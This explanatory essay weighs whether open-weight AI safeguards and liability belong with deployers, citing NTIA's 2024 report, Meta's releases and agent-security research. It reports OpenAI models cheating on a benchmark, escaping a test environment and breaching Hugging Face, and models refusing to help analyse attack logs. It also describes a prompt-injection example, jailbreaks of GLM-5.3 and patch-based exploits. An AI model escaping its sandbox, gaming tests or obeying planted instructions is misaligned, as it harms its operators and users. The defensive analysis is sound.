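# The case that safeguards and liability for open-weight AI belong with downstream deployers

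## The case for placing duties downstream, and who makes it

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. Weights are the numbers in a neural network, often many billions of them, that are adjusted during training and store what the model has learned. Meta, Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot AI publish the weights of some of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet.

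A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, see what people do with their copies, or shut those copies off. Many defenders of open release argue that, because the releaser cannot control what others build, the people who modify, deploy and use the model should do most of the work of preventing harm, and perhaps carry most of the legal responsibility when harm happens. The issue has become more pressing with agents, meaning software that uses a model to pursue a goal by calling tools and taking actions. A badly set up agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot could only give someone bad advice.

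### From releaser to user

Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 illustrates the chain. The model has 816 billion weights, about 42 billion of them active at any one step. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), people could download it on the first day from Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models, or from the model catalogues of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They could also pay one of seven companies, including Groq and Together AI, to run it for them. Meta recommended a tool called TorchTitan for changing the model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) lists TorchTitan support for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

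| Actor | What this actor decides | With Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Releaser | What to train on, which safeguards to train into the weights, what to test, whether to publish and under what licence | Meta |
| Host | Which weights to carry, what to ask of people before they download, when to take a model down | Hugging Face and the three cloud catalogues |
| Modifier | What further training to give the model, which can strengthen its safeguards or strip them out | Anyone with the hardware and a tool such as TorchTitan |
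| Deployer | Which tools, data and permissions the model gets, what filters and logs surround it, who may use it | Groq, Together AI, or any business that builds a product on the weights |
| User | What to ask the model to do | Customers of those products |

In practice, one person can fill the last three roles in the table at once. Meta advertised that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers, and someone who runs it that way at home chooses the fine-tuning data, permissions and tasks with no company watching. A firm like Together AI, by contrast, runs the weights on its own servers, so it can monitor traffic and cut off a customer much as a closed-model company can. But users don't have to go through such a firm, and those who want to avoid supervision will download the weights instead.

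With a hosted closed model, one company acts as releaser, host and, in large part, deployer. It trains the model, keeps the weights and runs them, so it can add a filter overnight, ban an account or withdraw the model altogether. Businesses that build on a closed model still make choices of their own, such as which tools to connect, so deployers matter there too. The big difference between open and closed models is what the developer can do after launch. When weights are public, the only safeguards that come with them are those trained into the weights, because any filter or monitor on the releaser's own servers doesn't apply to copies run elsewhere.

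### Three claims, one premise

Three separate claims sit inside the case for placing duties downstream.

1. Releasing weights should stay lawful. Someone who wants to test this claim has to compare the benefits of open release with the harm it adds.
2. Safeguards work best downstream. This is largely an engineering question about where in the chain a filter, a permission or a monitor actually stops harm.
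3. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused or failed to prevent, should fall downstream. Here it matters who could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost, who has the money to pay, and whom an injured person can find and sue.

A person can accept any one of these three claims and reject the others. Chainsaws, for example, are legal to sell, and the user is best placed to wear goggles and keep children away, but the manufacturer may still owe damages if the chain brake fails. This familiar combination includes the first two claims without the third.

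The premise about control supports the second claim fairly directly, at least for safeguards that have to operate while the model runs, because the releaser of a downloaded model isn't there to operate them. The third claim also requires an extra premise, roughly that people should answer only for what they could control at the moment of harm. That premise is open to dispute, since the releaser earlier controlled the training, the testing and the decision to publish.

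Developers' loss of control over open weights does not support the first claim, that release should be lawful, and may even weaken it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers can no longer revoke access or update the guardrails. Supporters of open weights count the same loss of control as a strength, because no single company can then decide who uses a model or how. The case for lawful release therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as competition, research and security, which its defenders mostly use in public.

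### What the signatories have asked for

In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gathered 1,821 signatures for its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, France's digital minister, and academics such as Arvind Narayanan. They wrote that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that governments can end up concentrating power if they rush into the wrong kind of regulation. This is a mild form of the first claim. They did not ask for a guaranteed right to publish weights, and they acknowledged holding different views on how developers should manage and release open models. The statement does not mention liability, and it uses "accountability" to mean public scrutiny and regulators' ability to monitor large systems.

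The same signatories granted that models can be "abused by malicious actors or deployed by ill-equipped developers", adding that this is equally true of proprietary technology. The point about ill-equipped developers complicates the case for leaving safeguards to deployers, because some deployers would be unable to provide them adequately.

The second claim became more explicit in March 2024, after the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had asked for comments on openness in AI. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, organised a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Its nearly 50 signatories included science policy think tanks, campaigners against housing discrimination and well-known computer scientists. According to Mozilla's (2024) summary, they asked the department to judge open models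 by the risk they add beyond closed ones, and cited research from Stanford and Princeton that had found little evidence of such added risk. They also wanted policy to focus more on applications than on models. They argued that where openness does make a risk worse, government is more likely to succeed by targeting how someone deploys a system than by restricting the sharing of information about models.

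That last argument resembles the second claim, but it concerns where *regulation* should apply. A regulator might target deployers because they are easier to identify, or because the harm is concrete by the time a model is deployed, whether or not deployers are best placed to build technical safeguards. Mozilla's summary does not mention liability, which Mozilla addressed separately in a submission to the US Senate. Meta and Hugging Face each sent the NTIA their own comments that year on where safeguards belong.

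By July 2026 the first claim was under pressure. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a free-to-download model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions. The letter, first published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and IBM. Within days, the list on Microsoft's copy (2026) had grown to include Amazon, Google and OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) put the total at 235 and credited Microsoft with guiding the effort.

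The signatories conceded the premise about control: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control". They added that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. From this they concluded only that prohibition would be the wrong response. They argued that defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They asked government for computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and restraint in regulating open models. On safeguards, they predicted that a broad community of researchers and developers would examine open models, develop protections and improve them over time, but they did not make anyone responsible for this work or say who should pay for harm.

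Their concession that modified versions are hard to trace would have weakened any argument they made for downstream liability. If it is right, an injured person may struggle to find the modifier who removed a safeguard, and the releaser may be the only party with a known address.

An incident that same month gave the signatories' point about closed models some support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a testing environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and breached Hugging Face's production systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, the models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. The incident is decent evidence that keeping weights private does not guarantee control and that defenders sometimes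 need a model no vendor can restrict, but it has no bearing on how to divide duties between the releaser of an open model and its deployers.

That summer, Nvidia came closest to making the second claim. Three days after the letter, it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other founding members. Nvidia wrote that attempts to weaken safeguards or use models for cyberattacks are not unique to open systems, and that such risks "must be managed wherever advanced AI is deployed". This places the work of managing risks at the point of deployment, but leaves open how much the releaser should have done first. Amodei, for Anthropic, declined to sign the letter and disputed its security argument in a reply.

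### Who stands to gain

Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, and every model people run creates more demand for them. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, which makes users of open models more valuable to Nvidia as future customers. Replit, which builds a product on other companies' models, gets more control and lower prices from open ones. OpenAI signed even though it sells mostly closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears a government that decides which models a company may offer, after it had to work closely with officials before releasing one of its own in June.

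Closed-model companies have ordinary commercial interests too. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold, and in July both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Cheap open models could reduce their profit margins. Axios reported that both companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that they stand to benefit if those models attract more scrutiny. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say the result could be regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that protect the largest firms from competitors. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban.

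None of this makes anyone's argument wrong, but it does affect what a coalition will sign. All four of the places that offered Muse Spark Open for download belong to signatories of the July letter, as do six of the seven companies that offered to run it. The list also includes many firms likely to deploy open models in their own products, such as DoorDash, Uber and Zoom. All of them gain if release stays lawful, but downstream liability would divide them because it would move costs from the releasers to the deployers. That may be why the letter doesn't mention downstream liability, though this is a guess. Either way, the omission is a reason not to count the 235 companies as supporters of the third claim.

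### Where Meta stands

Meta was for years the best-known American releaser of open weights, starting with its Llama models in February 2023. But in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Fortune (2025) read as a caveat to the company's open tradition. When Meta released its first Muse Spark model, it kept the weights private, which *Life After Llama* called a significant loss for developers who had built on Llama. Meta also kept the weights of version 1.1 private.

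On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg announced a partial return to open weights. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, described as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that advanced AI controlled by a few people, companies or governments would leave everyone else worse off (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). This is again an argument for the first claim. Nolan also saw commercial reasons for the move, since Meta's recent models had fallen short of its rivals' and openness would set the company apart. Zuckerberg made one commitment about the releaser's own duties, which was that Meta's independent board would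 have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

Meta kept its promise about version 1.2 a little over nine weeks later, releasing the model as Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it by some distance the strongest American open model now available, though still behind the best Chinese ones. By then it was no longer Meta's best model, and Meta was keeping its most capable ones closed. Meta had released version 1.3 in September and, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, would not say whether it would open the weights. Three days before the open release, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presented two models as the company's most capable to date. The Straits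 Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) describes both as closed.

Meta's handling of the release also complicates the second claim. It gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because, it said, open weights carry considerations of their own. Before publishing the model, it tested for the most severe risks against its own framework, and it attached a licence with limited commercial terms. A company convinced that safeguards belong only with deployers would have had little reason to do the extra training. Meta reported strong results across the risk categories it measured, but did not say in its announcement how well those safeguards survive fine-tuning or who is responsible if a modifier removes them.

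## Who can stop an AI agent from doing harm

AI agents are the best example in the case for downstream safeguards, because the deployer, not the releaser, usually decides which programs will carry out an agent's commands.

### The argument from control

Defenders of open weights rarely set the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Once people have downloaded a model, its releaser cannot see what they do with their copies, update those copies or withdraw them.
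2. The deployer chooses which tools an agent can use, what permissions it has and which of its actions need a person's approval.
3. The duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever controls the choices that could prevent it.

Conclusion: the duty to provide safeguards belongs with the deployer.

Few people dispute that developers who release a model's weights lose control of downloaded copies. In its March 2024 comments to the NTIA, Meta wrote that safety problems can be harder to fix in open models because the developer can't issue patches, as it could for ordinary software. When the NTIA asked whether anyone could regain control of weights that had already spread, Meta replied that it knew of no method that a determined and well-resourced person couldn't overcome.

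*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

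In its comments to the NTIA that March, Hugging Face pointed out that hosts keep some control, since they can attach a warning to a model, restrict who may download it or take it down. Hugging Face had taken such steps against GPT4chan, a model prone to producing harassing text, and against models that imitated people's voices or likenesses without consent. These steps make a model harder to find, but they don't affect existing copies or stop people from sharing copies directly.

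In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert argues that a model only generates outputs, while the people who build and configure an agent decide what it can reach and whether it may act alone. He writes that permissions, logs, approval steps and ways of undoing an action "determine who has control at the point where harm can still be prevented". Buytaert founded Drupal, free software for running websites, and describes himself as firmly in the open-weights camp.

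Meta and Hugging Face took similar positions in 2024. Meta asked policymakers to divide responsibility along the chain "with a focus on end-use" and to concentrate on responsible deployment of all models rather than whether their weights are public. Hugging Face wrote that the risks of open-weight models mostly resemble those of any other software component and depend on context, so policy should target particular uses.

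However, the argument's conclusion follows only if the releaser never controlled anything that could have prevented the harm, and the premises establish only that the releaser controls very little *after* release.

### A coding agent and a production database

Buytaert's example of an agent is a coding agent that generates a database command. A more detailed, invented case follows.

Suppose an online shop runs a coding agent on an open-weight model that a consultancy has fine-tuned on the shop's code. An engineer asks the agent to clear out old test data. The agent searches the project files and finds a password for the live database that holds customers' orders. It mistakes this database for a leftover test database and writes a command to delete it. The agent's software passes the command to a tool, which sends it to the database server. The server checks that the password allows deletions,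 then deletes the database along with the orders.

The shop, as the deployer, had the most chances to prevent the deletion. If it had given the agent read-only access, the server would have refused the command. The shop could also have kept the live database on a network that the agent couldn't reach, or set the software to hold every deletion until an engineer approved it. A recent backup would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have let the shop restore most of the data.

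The engineer, as the user, could have named the test database in the request or read the command before letting it run. But the engineer can only reject a command if the software displays it, so reviewing commands also depends on how the shop set up the agent.

The consultancy could have checked whether its modified model still paused before doing something irreversible. Modifiers have good reason to run such checks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

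The releaser, whose work was done months earlier, could have trained the model to ask before deleting anything, measured how often it failed to ask, and published the figure so the shop knew what to expect. But it couldn't have known that this shop kept a live password in its project files. A read-only password would have made the mistake impossible at this shop, while better training would have made it rarer for everyone who uses the model.

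The argument from control mostly holds for accidents like this one. The deployer has the cheapest and most reliable safeguards, and it knows which of its databases matter. But the same would be true if the shop had rented a closed model. Buytaert's own example of a coding agent is Claude Code, which Anthropic normally runs on its closed models. The database case supports giving deployers duties in general, but it gives no special reason to relieve those who release open models of their duties.

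### The tools Meta gives deployers

Many deployers could not build good safeguards from scratch, and Meta has published several for them. By the time of its 2024 comments, it offered Llama Guard, which screens another model's inputs and outputs, and CyberSecEval, a set of security tests. When it released Llama 4, Meta updated Llama Guard as part of what its *Responsible Use Guide* calls a system-level approach, and it added advice on building agents. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends that developers check all inputs and outputs against content rules suited to their own product. It also warns that no single guardrail prevents every risk and encourages developers to combine several. In effect, Meta advises deployers to treat the model as one part of a system that they have to make safe.

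Meta's most relevant tool for agents is LlamaFirewall. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LlamaFirewall* that neither fine-tuning nor chatbot guardrails fully secure agents that act on untrusted web pages and emails. Their main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an AI travel agent might open a page of hotel reviews containing hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to the attacker's website.

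LlamaFirewall has three main scanners, each at a different point in the agent's work. PromptGuard 2 is a small model that scans incoming text and flags attempts to override the agent's instructions. AlignmentCheck uses a much larger language model to check the agent's reasoning and proposed actions, and stops the agent if these drift from what the user asked for. CodeShield searches the code the agent writes for known kinds of security flaw.

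The team tested the system on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents carry out tasks while attackers try to hijack them. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, they used agents built on ten different language models, and without LlamaFirewall 17.6% of the attacks succeeded. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) gives the results by component:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
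|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 alone | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck alone | 2.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together | 1.75% |

The scanners cut successful attacks by nine tenths in simulation, but if the same rate held outside the simulation, an agent that met a thousand such attacks would still fall for 17 or 18 of them. The protection also lowered the agents' task-completion score from 47.7% to 42.7%, a drop of about a tenth, which gives a busy deployer a reason to switch the scanners off.

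The scanners' individual scores are mixed. On Meta's own test data, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and raised false alarms in 2.5% of harmless cases. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that 96% of CodeShield's warnings were correct but that it missed about a fifth of the insecure code. Deployers also have to set the tools up properly. PromptGuard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation recommends splitting longer texts and scanning every piece.

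LlamaFirewall might well have missed the shop's accident. Nobody had attacked the agent, so PromptGuard 2 would have had nothing to detect, and the command was valid code. AlignmentCheck would have had the best chance, but the agent mistook the live database for test data, so its reasoning would have looked faithful to the request. Other open guardrails have a similar weakness. Mozilla.ai tested several for *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and found some promise against prompt injection, but critical gaps in protecting function calls, the steps at which an agent uses a tool.

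A fixed rule is more dependable than a model's judgement for stopping an agent's harmful actions. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* explains that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, lets a deployer run a script before each tool use to block or rewrite dangerous commands. A rule against deleting live databases would apply the same way every time, but someone has to anticipate the danger and write the rule.

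Chennabasappa told Help Net Security that LlamaFirewall works with any AI system, open or closed, whose developers can add security measures. Meta uses it in its own products. The tool supports the claim that agents need safeguards where they are deployed, but it also shows how much deployers rely on large AI companies to provide them. A model releaser with Meta's money can build and test a scanner once, and thousands of small firms that could never have built their own can then use it.

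### What the releaser still controls

If duties depend on control, releasers have duties too, because they control a model's training, testing and publication before deployers use it. Meta, Hugging Face and Buytaert all accept that releasers have this control.

Meta told the NTIA that because nobody can regain control of released weights, it relied on assessing models and reducing risks before release, and on the wider community to help find problems afterwards. More than 350 people had tested Llama 2 by trying to make it misbehave, and Meta had checked whether the model could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta had also held back the weights of Audiobox, an audio model, partly because people might use it to impersonate someone's voice.

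Hugging Face wrote that developers could benefit from strict guidelines on safe design because they control the relevant properties of a model, such as whether its training data covers nuclear devices. It cited StarCoder 2, a programming model whose developers removed known malware from the training data to make the model harder to adapt for misuse.

Buytaert goes furthest in dividing responsibility. He would make model developers answer for testing and release decisions, hosts for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

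So his principle does not show that safeguards belong with the deployer alone. If anything, the releaser has a stronger duty to be careful before release because it loses control afterward, just as a carmaker that could never recall a car would have more reason to test the brakes.

Buytaert's comparison with his own software illustrates this, although he uses it for another purpose. He says the Drupal project isn't responsible when someone runs a fraudulent website on its code, but does control how it handles security flaws. When someone reports a flaw privately, the project prepares a fix, then publishes it and tells site owners to upgrade. The releaser of an open model can't correct mistakes as effectively. It can publish an improved version, as Meta did with later Llama models, but nobody has to switch, and someone who wants the flaw will keep the old copy.

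Buytaert recognises that releasing a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over it. He would let a government block publication only if it had clear evidence that release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already make it, and that blocking release would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached this level of danger, but he thought one eventually would.

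Defenders of open weights disagree about which of the releaser's duties should be compulsory. In 2024 Meta called it premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks, and asked the government to build agreement on standards before turning to "hard law". Hugging Face wanted the government to prioritise requirements for safe design in both development and deployment.

Özcan and colleagues think that voluntary testing is too weak. They complain that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework. They want developers to release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. This goes well beyond Buytaert's position, because it requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough instead of requiring the government to show that it is too dangerous.

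### Deployers who don't want safeguards

The shop in the database example wanted to keep its orders. But a criminal who uses an agent to break into other companies' databases is also a deployer, and has no reason to install LlamaFirewall or ask anyone for approval.

The most serious problem with placing safeguards only downstream is that the deployer may be malicious. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off filters that sit outside the model. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Safeguards trained into the weights can be removed too, so the releaser cannot fully stop a malicious deployer either.

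Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, distinguishes reckless use of AI from deliberate misuse. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with the software-sharing platform GitHub, lists 15 measures and divides them among model developers, modifiers, hosts and application makers. It suggests that product-safety rules should also aim to prevent reckless use, such as a badly informed firm deploying a model carelessly. Deliberate misuse may call for measures outside AI, such as biosecurity controls.

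Meta made a similar argument about phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords or spread malicious software. It told the NTIA that restricting language models would do little, because criminals don't need them to write such messages, and that measures such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, protect people better. The argument is persuasive for phishing, where the intended victims can defend themselves fairly easily, but much less so for biological weapons, where a defence might take months to develop and the harm would be hard to reverse.

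The releaser's decisions before publication matter a great deal for the most dangerous misuse. The practical question is whether the releaser can change a model in ways that a hostile deployer would struggle to undo.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

The most promising answer so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents that might teach a model about biological threats.

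The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, for the final phase of training only, a small model reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

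The team tested the models with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. It removed questions that a model could answer by guesswork, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test. The filtered models did much worse on this material than the unfiltered one, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

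The filtered models resisted attempts to teach the missing knowledge back, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times what safeguards added after the main training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid another safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. Filtering is therefore useful to developers who worry that people modifying their models will undo safeguards by accident as well as on purpose.

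But a model can still use knowledge it lacks if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, much as a search tool would. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to the filter made this attack less effective, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage.

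This finding supports duties for both releasers and deployers. The releaser can filter what goes into the model's training, but a company that then attaches a search tool can unintentionally undo part of that work. A malicious deployer could do the same on purpose. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could search directly for anything the tool can find, so the model may not add much.

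The study is limited evidence about today's agents because its models were less than a hundredth the size of Muse Spark Open, and the team tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a plan. Filtering also would not have helped the online shop, where the agent deleted the wrong database, because a useful coding agent has to know how to delete databases.

### What releasers can't yet do

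Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer, several of which concern filtering training data. Another team found filtering ineffective when they applied it to OpenAI's gpt-oss. The evidence so far suggests that filtering works better at limiting knowledge of broad fields of science than at preventing general tendencies, such as a willingness to be abusive. Nobody knows how well it can work where harmful and useful skills overlap, as they do in hacking and defending against hackers. It is also unclear whether larger models need heavier filtering, or whether they could piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes their results hard to compare.

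Training methods that make a model resist tampering are at an earlier stage. Casper and colleagues think these methods can at best make harmful changes burdensome, not impossible. That could still help, because many people who would misuse a model have limited skill and patience. Since tampering would still be possible, releasers should test how a model behaves after it. Testing only the original version reveals little about what a determined person could turn it into.

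A releaser can also delay the irreversible step of publishing the weights. In a staged release, it first gives people limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only if it is satisfied. Until then, it can still change the safeguards or abandon the release. Meta did something similar with the first Llama model, which it initially offered to researchers. A staged release won't reveal every danger, especially if the worst users wait for the full release, but it gives the releaser some of the control that defenders of open weights say releasers lack.

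Once a model's weights are released, the remaining task is to track where they go. Casper and colleagues call for better ways to trace a modified model back to its source and to study how people use it. Open models often pass through several modifiers in different countries, and any of them could introduce a harmful behaviour. Without better tracing, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the fault lay in the original weights, a later modification or the way the deployer set up the agent.

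## The NTIA's 2024 report and the test of added risk

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among many other things, told the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with downloadable weights and recommend a policy to the White House. The NTIA handled this for the department and received 332 comments, including ones from Meta and Hugging Face in 2024. The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) came out nine months after the order.

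The order limited the study to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

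The NTIA had doubts about judging models by size. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was beating the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks, and people were using models far below the threshold to generate child abuse images.

### What counts as added risk

The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, an approach that commenters generally supported. A risk counts as marginal only if it passes three comparisons:

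1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. Future open models would add to the risk that already comes from the open models in circulation.

The third comparison matters mostly for proposals to restrict weights, because nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. The agency weighed the benefits of openness in the same way.

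A recent experiment with the Firefox browser is a good case to try the test on. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required a victim only to visit the attacker's website.

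On the first comparison, some closed models can build attacks like these too, but their developers can screen users and block requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the results for that model.

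The second comparison is harder. Skilled people were writing attacks on browsers long before GLM-5.3, and free hacking tools such as Metasploit have existed for years. The model makes attacks faster and cheaper to write, and more people could try. How much harm follows depends on how many would-be attackers lacked only the skill or the money, which a laboratory test can't measure.

The result of the third comparison depends on when it is made. Before Z.ai published the weights, GLM-5.3 would have added a good deal of risk. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's strongest result for an open model. Now that the weights are out, an equally capable model from another company would add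 very little risk.

If regulators compare each new model only with the last one, a long series of small increases in risk could pass the test while the total risk keeps growing. The NTIA recognized part of this weakness and warned that its approach did not make it wise to release an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones already existed.

### Why the NTIA chose monitoring

The NTIA considered three policies. The government could restrict the publication of weights, for example through a ban, export controls or compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous models from criminals and hostile states, but it would slow safety research and push investment abroad. It would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights. The government could instead leave open models alone or subsidise them, which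 would burden developers least but make it harder for officials to notice a growing danger.

The agency recommended the third policy, monitoring the risks and building the capacity to respond. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate in 2024 or that they never would be. It would consider restrictions only when the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

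The report's plan had three stages. First, the government would collect evidence, partly by auditing the best closed models, since these indicate what open models will be able to do later. Next, it would compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance for each kind of risk. Finally, if a risk crossed its threshold, the government would act, either on the weights or elsewhere. Thresholds also help with the problem of small steps, because the government can use them to track the total risk.

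The NTIA gave an example about weapons with two indicators: how much expertise someone needs with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If a person with a master's degree could make a weapon using materials from a specialist supplier who faces no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If making the weapon still took a doctorate and the law already controlled the materials tightly, the government would do nothing. If an average person could make it despite tight controls on the materials, the only option left in the example is to restrict the models.

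The NTIA acknowledged that the plan has a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they might not find evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights until after the weights are released.

### How far the report supports the downstream case

Defenders of downstream safeguards can fairly cite the NTIA's statement that "the most effective risk reduction" would often come "downstream of the model weights". But its examples include controls on dangerous materials, better moderation on social platforms, email filters that catch more phishing, and computer systems that withstand attack. Most of this work would fall to people who have never worked with the model. A laboratory supplier that vets its customers, for example, is downstream of the weights but neither modifies nor deploys the model. The statement is therefore better support for strengthening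 society's defences than for giving duties to deployers.

The downstream case gets more support from another passage, where the NTIA pointed out that a company turning an open model into a therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental health content, which a general-purpose developer might never think of. The NTIA also observed that accidental security flaws, which a deployer wants to avoid, are easier to prevent than harm a deployer intends. The case of the criminal's agent showed the same limit on downstream safeguards.

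The NTIA also accepted that releasers lose control of published weights, but it didn't conclude that deployers can simply take over. The provider of a hosted model can screen what users send and mix safety examples into customers' fine-tuning data, but these methods "do not reliably work" on models with public weights. A conscientious deployer can rebuild some of the lost protection, but other copies of the model will run without it.

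The NTIA did not say who should be regulated. It called the question of how rules should apply to each layer of AI, from model to finished product, worth exploring but "beyond the scope of this Report". Its recommendations don't assign liability to anyone.

The NTIA also left out agents. In an endnote on the risk of AI escaping human control, it wrote that agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, so it couldn't usefully discuss the danger in more depth. Someone who cites the report in an argument about today's agents is applying it to technology the NTIA set aside.

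So the report backs lawful release for the models of 2024 and gives partial support to downstream safeguards. It offers nothing for downstream liability.

### The policymaking runway

The NTIA called the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway". Restrictions on weights work best during that time, because once an open model with the ability is released, the model may be impossible to remove from circulation. In 2024 the agency expected open models to catch up "within months or years".

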